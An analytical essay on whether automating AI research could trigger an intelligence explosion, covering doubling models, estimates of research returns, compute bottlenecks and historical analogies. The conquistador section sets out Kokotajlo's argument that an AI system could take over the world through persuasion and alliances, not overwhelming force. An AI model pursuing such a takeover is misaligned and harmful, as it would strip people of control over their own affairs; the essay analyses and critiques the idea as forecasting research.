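Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual and because AI companies can study their own workflows and generate their own training data. They expect chip work to take longer because designers learn much of it through apprenticeship and factories need robots, which have improved slowly. The software loop will therefore probably start first, but it is also the least likely to keep going by itself. The chance of acceleration rises to about 75% with software and chip technology together, and to about 90% with all three loops. These odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

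If robots can build every part of a chip factory, including more robots, then doubling their number doubles their output, and better robot designs increase it further. This is why the slowest feedback loop, the one that includes building factories, is the most likely to produce a runaway. A runaway could therefore happen eventually without a hard takeoff, because one that has to wait for factories would take years.

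The ceilings also limit how far a runaway could go. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced a jump about the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. An increase of thirteen powers of ten would produce a little more than four such jumps, which might be enough to transform the world but would still be a finite gain.

### The doubling model

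The software loop has a simple mathematical form. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let R be all the research anyone has done on it so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times A doubles for each doubling of R:

A = R^r

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then does twice as much research per month, so research proceeds at a rate proportional to A:

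dR/dt = cA = cR^r

where c is a constant. This is the growth equation from the population curves again, with r in place of 1 + b, so it reaches infinity at a finite date if r is greater than 1.

One can also see this by timing the doublings. For A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The amount of new research in that step is proportional to R, and the speed of research is proportional to R^r, so the step takes a time proportional to R^(1−r). By the next doubling, R has grown by 2^(1/r), so the time has changed by a factor of

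(2^(1/r))^(1−r) = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, this factor is 1 and every doubling takes the same amount of time. In the table, the first doubling of A takes one unit of time.

| r | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | First ten doublings take | The whole endless series takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times as long | about 18,000 | for ever |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 25 | for ever |
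| 1 | equally long | 10 | for ever |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the first doubling takes six months and r is 1.2, the growth model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. Real AI development would diverge from it well before then. The seventh doubling takes three months, about as long as it takes to train a leading AI model today. Unless developers then find faster ways to pass improvements on to the next system, this delay will limit the pace and the acceleration will stop. Developers can tune a finished AI model much faster than they can train a new one, and AI might shorten training itself, so doublings could still take less than three months. But a growth model that omits the delay is least reliable during the last few doublings, where it predicts the fastest growth.

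Even if r is below 1, progress could be very fast for a while, because the amount of research may jump when AI first takes it over. Suppose it jumps tenfold and r is 0.8. The first doubling of software efficiency then takes a tenth of the time it used to, and each later one takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. Progress falls back to its old pace after about 13 doublings, when software is ten thousand times as efficient. The old pace would have produced about five doublings in the same time. This would not be an explosion in the strong sense, but the difference might not matter to people living through it.

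### What the estimates of r can settle

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Davidson and colleagues report two sets of results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research input across several areas of AI. After adjusting for other kinds of progress, among other things, Davidson and Houlden put r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

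Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a third estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assume that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and that research effort, counting both people and the chips they use for experiments, has also tripled each year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives a return of 1, which is on the dividing line.

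The top and bottom rows of the table show the ends of the Davidson and Houlden range. If the first doubling takes six months, an r of 3.6 gives infinitely many doublings within about fifteen months, while an r of 0.4 makes the second doubling take seventeen months and the fifth thirty-two years. A range that includes both is of little use for forecasting. The central estimate of 1.2 implies a runaway, but Davidson and colleagues, allowing for the uncertainty, put the chance that the software loop keeps accelerating at only about 50%.

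More data of the same kind might not narrow the range much. Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the improvement in AI that growth in computing power doesn't explain. Their estimates for recent years run from threefold to tenfold a year. Research effort is equally hard to measure, because you can't tell from a company's staff numbers how many employees do research. The value of r also need not stay constant. The data used to estimate it come from a period when a few thousand people did the research and the number of chips grew every year, but the forecast concerns a period when millions of AI systems do the research on existing chips.

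### Harder problems

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson objected that people make the easiest improvements first, so a smarter designer also faces a harder design problem. The philosopher David Thorstad builds on this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained acceleration until machines far surpass humans is an extraordinary claim, and that its defenders need a correspondingly strong case. His evidence includes Moore's law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

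This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that progress takes no extra effort, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. An eighteenfold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. That is roughly five doublings of output per doubling of effort, and Davidson and colleagues get about the same number for computing power per dollar. So chip design became much harder and still had an r of about 5. If the chips had been able to do the research, progress would have accelerated. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work than the last, provided that the capacity to do the work grows faster than the difficulty.

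Thorstad's second argument, which this doesn't answer, is that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. If intelligence works like that, a runaway in software efficiency might raise intelligence only modestly. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale. Each step of 200 points in a chess rating multiplies the stronger player's odds by the same factor, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. A runaway depends on how much AI research a system can do, which can be measured without deciding which scale of intelligence is right.

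### Slow experiments and scarce chips

The philosopher Max More, another of Vinge's commentators in 1998, argued that however fast a superintelligence thinks, it has to wait for experiments in the outside world. In AI research, most experiments are training runs, which need chips. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models.

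How much this matters depends on whether more researchers can make up for scarce chips. If they can, adding many AI researchers speeds up progress even on a fixed stock of chips; otherwise, the extra researchers have to wait for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu investigated this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies. In the first version of their model, researchers and chips could largely replace each other. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, adding researchers was of little use without more chips, and vice versa. In their paper with Cunningham and others, Whitfill and Wu call these findings inconclusive.

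The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence in 2025 that they may not be able to, since algorithms have improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to a million then adds nothing until more chips raise T.

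Under that formula, a software-only runaway is impossible. But Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation of the same evidence. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that would be more useful with more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that help without more chips, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

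Even with enough chips, a million researchers working in parallel don't do a million times as much as one, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues that this could delay a runaway even after AI does all the research. Past estimates of r already include some of this loss, because the field grew by hiring people to work in parallel. But those estimates come from a workforce that doubled or tripled in a year, which is far less than a jump from thousands to millions. Making AI researchers smarter or faster, not just more numerous, would avoid much of the problem.

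### Progress in the wrong things

A runaway in AI research might also fail to produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding, much of mathematics and making a program run faster, and the loop of AI improving AI needs only these skills. Software efficiency could therefore run away, and machines could solve famous problems in mathematics, while AI improved much more slowly at messy work such as running a business. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, likewise disputes the usual assumption that general superintelligence arrives soon after companies automate AI research.

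The narrowness may also stop the loop. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only low-hanging apples. A company that buys the robot sees a burst of progress, then again has to wait for humans with ladders to reach the rest. Some kinds of improvement also run out. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, research can make the code at most twice as fast.

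Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than with others, which would produce growth spurts. During a spurt, progress would accelerate just as it would at the start of a runaway. They add that narrow progress might spill over into broad progress, which none of the evidence rules out. For instance, an AI system searching for better test scores might find a method that lets models learn from very little experience.

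### What companies measured in 2026

The 2026 figures are striking, and nearly all of them come from companies reporting on themselves. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic reported that in August its AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in its post about the measure that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the number of lines of code the company accepted per engineer per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise, over six months, in the share of its research computing that went to running AI coders. The programmer Simon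 Willison (2026) highlighted an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

Most of these numbers measure how much companies use AI, but a runaway depends on how much faster they make progress as a result. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, people could have no more than a tenth of the original work left. Anthropic has already run into this effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude produced more code. AI's rising share of the work can also include tasks that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the same distinction and does not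 treat growing AI participation as proof of sustained self-improvement.

Experts interpret the same facts differently. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who think fully automated research is coming and others who see AI in the laboratory as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Surveys of productivity come closer to measuring the right quantity, but people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools are much better now, but self-reports are still unreliable. In a METR survey of technical workers in 2026, respondents reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's researchers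 reported a factor of about four.

Cunningham and colleagues turned this evidence into a test for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI alone is enough to keep speeding up progress, with no growth in staff or chips. They multiply three numbers:

- the return to research, which corresponds to r;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

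If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates itself. In the doubling model above, AI does all the research and doubling its efficiency doubles the amount of research, so the second and third numbers multiply to 1 and the whole product equals r.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Multiplying computing power by about 2.7 has raised the index by roughly 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. If the return to research is 1, research effort must also grow by a factor of 2.7 over those 6.5 points, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the test is whether switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 makes Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

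To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues go back to February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than the leading Claude model of that month. Anthropic's staff believe productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, a figure Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Even a fourfold rise would mean a gain of about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The twofold gain at the top of METR's survey would mean only about 4% per point.

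The conclusion is also fragile in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every technique and not just the first stage of training. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% exceeds it. The 9% is also an average over a period that began with almost no gain, so the current figure may be higher. Cunningham and Whitfill, writing on METR's website (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

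### The September warning

Two weeks after that paper's September version, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They argue that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and that this could compress years of progress into months or less. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among them, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. Some of them have access to internal evidence that outsiders lack, but they also work for companies that gain if investors believe in rapid progress. Their call for tighter supervision of those companies makes it less likely that they are writing to promote them.

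The paper's case starts from the few thousand people who work on the most advanced AI today. The paper estimates that once AI reaches expert level, a single company's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), the paper calculates from past data that, if nothing blocked the process, progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half, and a year's work would take about five weeks. According to Qubit, the year and a half begins when the research is fully automated.

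The doubling model shows roughly what that requires. A tripling of efficiency each year means a doubling every seven and a half months. From that starting rate, with r at 1.2, progress reaches ten times today's pace within eighteen months only if automation first makes research nearly three times as fast. The first doubling would then take less than three months, about the length of a big training run. So the tenfold figure needs either a large initial jump or an r well above 1.2, and either way the delays must be short. Neither is absurd, given millions of new researchers, but the two sides disagree mostly about the condition "if nothing blocked the process". According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper's list of possible obstacles includes limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns to research.

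The warning and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues are compatible because the warning concerns what might happen after full automation, while the calculation concerns the strength of the loop now. Exame reports that the 22 researchers think the explosion has not begun, but that the newest systems are probably getting close to the tipping point.

### Signs that would come first

Since r could be above or below 1, it is more practical to ask whether anyone would notice a runaway early. Commonly cited statistics, such as the share of code that AI writes, would be as high in a growth spurt that was about to fade as in a runaway. *From Grind to Grasp* proposes a stricter test, in which a system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. This has to continue along a sequence of systems, since one such step is weak evidence of a runaway.

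The formula of Cunningham and colleagues suggests some specific things to measure. The most direct is how much extra research each new model makes possible. If careful experiments inside a company found that every additional point on the capabilities index raised research output by 15% or more, and the figure kept rising, the loop would be close to sustaining itself. Another is whether algorithms take less time to double in efficiency while staff and chips stay roughly constant. If staff and chips are growing, a shorter doubling time proves nothing, because companies have been expanding both very quickly and would expect faster progress anyway.

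Research budgets could provide a third sign. If companies spend their money sensibly, the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems shows how much those systems contribute. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by a factor for how much a more capable system is worth compared with more copies of the old one, which existing studies put at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers. That figure is very rough because the factor comes from old data. Still, a company whose share had risen from a tenth to a half would have important evidence that it might be approaching a runaway.

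Outsiders can't currently check any of this. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on running AI for research, and they ask companies to publish this along with the growth in their algorithmic efficiency. The September paper recommends making similar reports compulsory and placing auditors inside the companies. GovAI's summary lists the extent of automation, the pace of progress, the division of spending and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions.

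The measurements would also have to be much better than current ones. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of seven and a half months, the next three doublings take 6.7, 6.0 and 5.3 months. Estimates of today's pace differ by a factor of two, so nobody could detect that trend with confidence until it had run for several years. By the time the pace had unmistakably doubled, half the time before growth becomes infinite in the model would have passed, leaving almost three years at an r of 1.2 and less than ten months at 3.6.

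## What do earlier ruptures in history show?

When neither growth curves nor models of AI research give a reliable date, a forecaster can still look at earlier upheavals. The forecaster first chooses a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, and then takes from it a base rate, which is how often and how fast something happened in those cases. Writers on the singularity have compared it with the industrial revolution, the atomic bomb, the Spanish conquests in the Americas, the electrification of factories, the printing press and religious prophecies of the end of the world.

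Comparisons with earlier ruptures often treat three separate questions as one: whether the change was sudden, whether anyone foresaw it, and whether foresight would have helped. A slow change can still surprise everyone, and someone who predicts an event correctly may be unable to do anything about it.

### The industrial revolution

Hanson treats the industrial revolution as the latest jump between growth modes. Other writers use it to argue that even the best thinkers of a period can live through a rupture without recognizing it.

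Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engine entered commercial use. Smith explained how trade and the division of labour made countries richer, but he thought a country would eventually acquire all the wealth that its soil, climate and position allowed, after which wages and profits would be low. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would keep straining the food supply and hold most people near subsistence. David Ricardo, writing in 1817, expected a growing population to push farming onto worse and worse land until profits fell too low for anyone to invest. All three thought growth would reach a limit, but British income per head has since risen more than tenfold.

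Malthus's error is instructive because his mechanism, which Kremer's model also uses, held for most of human history and was just beginning to weaken when he described it.

The economists also had little growth to notice. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per head grew by about 1.6% a year between 1800 and 1830. Nicholas Crafts revised this to about 0.5% in the 1980s, mainly because the fast-growing cotton and iron industries were still a small part of the economy. At 0.5% a year, income rises by about a sixth in thirty years, an increase that a war or a few bad harvests could hide. Growth picked up properly only after about 1830. DeLong distinguishes two stages, one from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and another from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns of modern life.

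So the change was gradual by the standard of a human life. This does not refute Hanson's steps, since a century is short compared with the farming economy's doubling time. But it means that a "jump" in his sense can seem gradual to the people living through it, and the next one could take ten years and still fit his pattern.

Someone who knew in 1800 what industrial cities would be like could have argued for sewers and for limits on children's working hours a generation before Britain got them. People did act on the forecasts they had. Malthus's ideas helped to shape the Poor Law of 1834, which was meant to make poor people enter workhouses to get relief, partly because its supporters feared that more generous help would only produce more poor people.

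### The singularity as something in the past

The Industrial Revolution, which Smith and Ricardo failed to foresee, may deserve to be called the singularity. The statistician Cosma Shalizi calls it that in a blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), and adds that it "was over by the close of 1918". He lists the expected features of a singularity that had already appeared, beginning with technology that grew so unpredictably that long-term extrapolation failed "even when attempted by geniuses". In a longer extract in The New Atlantis, his list also includes the fusion of humanity and machines and the creation of vast, inhuman systems of information-processing, such as the self-regulating market. In *The Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Terry Bisson makes the same point with a story about driving his elderly mother past the neon signs around her small town. She was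 delighted and asked what had happened, and his answer is that the singularity had.

An older version of the idea appears in an email debate about Vinge's essay (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Damien Sullivan argued that companies and markets were already superhuman intelligences. He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet organisations produced both. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind, but makes decisions that rest on more prior work than any mind could do. Language, money, writing and law made such organisations possible, and the organisations can also reorganise themselves, so Sullivan concluded that "the Singularity happened already". Vinge recalled in the same debate that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had said much the same thing.

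Shalizi's singularity consists of fast, disorienting change and, unlike Vinge's, needs no mind smarter than a person. Sullivan keeps the superhuman intelligence but locates it in organisations, which makes his claim easier to test against Good's argument. Companies did help to create better companies, but slowly, because they consist of people, who think at human speed and take about twenty years to raise and train. Software that people can copy would not have that limit. Sullivan's example therefore shows that superhuman abilities can exist for centuries without runaway improvement, but it is weak evidence about a kind of intelligence that multiplies faster than people do.

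*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another reason to think the comparison is too mild. When machines took over from muscles, people moved into work that used their brains. If machines take over that work too, it is unclear what work people would move into next.

Shalizi has since developed his view into a research programme. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, describe AI as a new way of organising relations between people, comparable to markets and bureaucracies, and as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". They think nobody can predict the consequences, but that social scientists and computer scientists can study them as they happen. A hard takeoff would leave only days for such study, whereas Britain had decades to study factory towns and pass laws about them.

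### The atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a very sudden change. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose only from half that of TNT to twice that. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). On the earlier trend, that increase would have taken around seven thousand years.

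The bomb is also the standard example in discussions of foresight. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses it to warn against trusting experts who say that human-level AI is far off. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*. Soon afterwards, while crossing a London street, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split more than one other atom. He applied for a patent the next year and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

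Szilard had a mechanism, but he did not know which element would make it work, and he spent years looking at the wrong ones. By December 1938 he had lost so much hope that he wrote to the Admiralty that it need not maintain the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found the evidence that uranium atoms split. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released. We also contrast the two men only because we know how the search turned out. Many other scientists have had a plausible mechanism with one part missing and never found the part, and nobody tells stories about the colleagues who doubted them.

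Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, gives several possible reasons why the jump was so large. Nuclear fission was a new source of energy, a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. She also mentions that people understood the possibility late, when it was already worth a huge effort. In the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one commenter argues that physics alone cannot explain the suddenness, because engineers also had to scale up uranium and plutonium production. Another replies that this kind of analysis lets people choose the period and measure that fit their story. The choice of measure does matter here, since Grace found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

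Szilard's foresight gave him some influence over who built the bomb first, but almost none over how it was used. In 1939, he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that helped start the American programme. He also persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, misled by a faulty measurement of their own, pursued heavy water, which was scarcer. But Germany never came close to a bomb, and in 1945 Szilard organised an unsuccessful petition against using the American one on Japan.

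### Small forces and large empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks an AI system could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. His evidence is the conquest of the Americas by a handful of Europeans in the early sixteenth century. He disagrees with some people's assumption that a takeover would require that much strength, and therefore almost godlike technology.

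His essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* gives the numbers. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Hernán Cortés made the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Afonso de Albuquerque, the third case, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within a few years, against opponents whose technology was much closer to his own.

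In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey him. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and a rival may change sides without fighting. Better weapons helped, but many of Cortés's men exchanged metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Kokotajlo suspects experience made much of the difference, since Pizarro could copy Cortés and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports and building forts along the African coast.

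The analogy is weakest on how much the Spaniards themselves contributed to the conquest. Only about one in a hundred soldiers on Cortés's side was Spanish. The Tlaxcalans, who supplied many of the others, had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs, so one could equally describe the war as a native uprising that the Spanish joined and later took over. Smallpox also killed people on all sides and threw the region into chaos. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, and after reading several histories he withdrew a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of disruption. But the two most dramatic cases, Mexico and Peru, both involved epidemics, and Peru had just been through a civil war.

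When asked about failed expeditions, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, and four survived. Kokotajlo claims only that a small force can occasionally win. A few successes are enough to support that, but estimating how likely it is would require counting the failures too. An AI system would also lack the experience that he thinks was decisive, unless reading about conquest or being more intelligent can replace it.

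The Spanish took two years to capture the Aztec capital and far longer to gain direct control of the country. The Aztec rulers had no earlier case to learn from. When American warships arrived in Japan in 1853, its leaders already knew how Britain had defeated China in the Opium War. Over the following decades they rebuilt their army and economy and kept their independence. Foresight helped Japan because it also had time to act and a fairly clear idea of what to copy.

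### The slow electric motor

Economists often use electricity to argue that AI will change the world gradually. In the classic account, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity.

A nineteenth-century factory had one large steam engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved them little. The big gains came when every machine had its own small motor, because a factory could then arrange its machines in the order of the work instead of around the shafts, preferably on one floor. That meant new buildings, and few owners wanted to abandon old ones that still worked. In 1900, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical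 power in American factories. Their share passed half in the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power stations opened, and manufacturing productivity surged only then.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to follow a similar course. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant, but that people should not think of AI as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, each of which has its own pace. They say that adoption in areas where safety matters lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly. In slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over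 decades".

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that this reasoning skips a step. Even if the effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself, for instance, whereas AI might do part of the reorganising that its own adoption requires. It would still have to wait for licences, liability rules, new buildings and people's trust.

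The electricity comparison also concerns only one route by which AI could matter, which is adoption by millions of firms and households. The software loop described by Davidson and colleagues runs inside a few AI companies, which can use their own tools without anyone else's permission. Those companies could reach superintelligence while hospitals were still deciding how to use AI. Nuclear weapons changed world politics without being adopted by firms or households. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. According to daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a summary of a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the two see little middle ground between their view and that scenario because the two sides disagree about how technology changes society. That disagreement is probably about which of these routes matters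 more.

### Ten very large jumps

It's easy to find one historical case that supports almost any view, so AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to measure many cases in the same way. It looked for discontinuities, meaning jumps in a measured trend equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity had been growing by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new invention has raised it to 800 today, that is 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

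They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them. Many of these came from sparse or noisy data. Ten events produced a jump of more than a century that also stood clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend:

- the Pyramid of Djoser;
- the steamship *Great Eastern*;
- the first and second working transatlantic telegraph cables;
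- the first non-stop transatlantic flight;
- the George Washington Bridge;
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War;
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile;
- nuclear weapons;
- a ceramic superconductor that worked at over 90 degrees above absolute zero.

This study offers several possible base rates. About 32% of the trends had at least one large, clear jump. Such jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, but they accounted for 14% of all progress. The annual rate can be used to argue against expecting a rupture, and either of the other figures can be used to argue for it.

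AI Impacts' results don't describe technology in general, because its researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They also paid for suggestions, with rewards of $50 to $500 for strong historical examples, according to Discover. AI Impacts therefore regards its results as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. The cases also overlap, since four of the ten events come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic.

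The size of a jump depends heavily on what one measures. For a message of 140 characters, the first transatlantic cable represented about two thousand years of progress, but it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The size of a jump also depends on the trend used for comparison. Compared with a straight or exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of its time. But the Royal Navy's largest warships had been growing along a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and compared with that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. The *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure that never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

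Some of the jumps could have been predicted. Aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903, but they had no effect on the transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, flew at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Ballistic missiles are a clearer case, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Anyone who compared the rising speed of rockets with that of aircraft could have forecast that the first missile with enough range would break the record by a huge margin.

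Both AI trends in the study were smooth. Chess programs improved so steadily that being four years ahead of trend in 2008 stood out, and AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the boom in neural networks in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend. Two cases are too few to support much, and the aeroplane shows that smooth progress in one measure can produce a jump in another once the first crosses a threshold. AI could get steadily better at research for years and then, fairly suddenly, become good enough to work without people.

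### The printing press and the plunge

The printing press is not on the list of ten. Book production doubled about every 104 years before the press and about every 43 years after it, but the data are too noisy to show a clear jump. The press still became the centre of a dispute over AI.

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of the fossil-fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. He thinks we would still choose to have the press, even though it contributed perhaps to the Wars of Religion as well as to the scientific revolution. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including the one in which AI kills everyone. He distrusts long chains of argument about such futures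 because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated, coherent world, so people who keep arguing talk themselves into pessimism. He says we should "take the plunge" because the stable period that most Americans have lived through is ending with or without AI.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had inferred "it'll be fine" from "we can't predict anything". If astronomers saw an alien starship approaching Earth, we'd have no idea what would happen, but that would be no reason to relax. We also couldn't show that the danger was small by listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance, because the scenarios aren't equally likely and we could divide them up however we pleased.

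Cowen's history is too sweeping. In the mid-1480s, about thirty years before Martin Luther's protest, the archbishop of Mainz set up a commission to vet translations into German because he feared what ordinary readers would make of sacred texts. He recognised the danger to his own church, though he didn't foresee modern science. Recognising it helped him little because he couldn't control presses in dozens of other cities.

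The good record of past inventions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only people whose ancestors survived every earlier invention can look back on that record, so they would see the same one whether the risks had been tiny or their ancestors had been lucky. Cowen also makes forecasts of his own, so he is not agnostic. He expects the benefits of AI to outweigh the harms considerably and hopes that it will extend American dominance.

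Alexander, however, passes over the best part of Cowen's case. Cowen expects great upheaval, does not promise that things will be fine, and has funded some research on making AI safe. He argues that "ongoing stasis" isn't available, so the risks of going ahead should be compared with those of a world without AI. That's a fair demand, but meeting it requires estimating both sets of risks, which is the sort of forecasting that Cowen tells people to give up.

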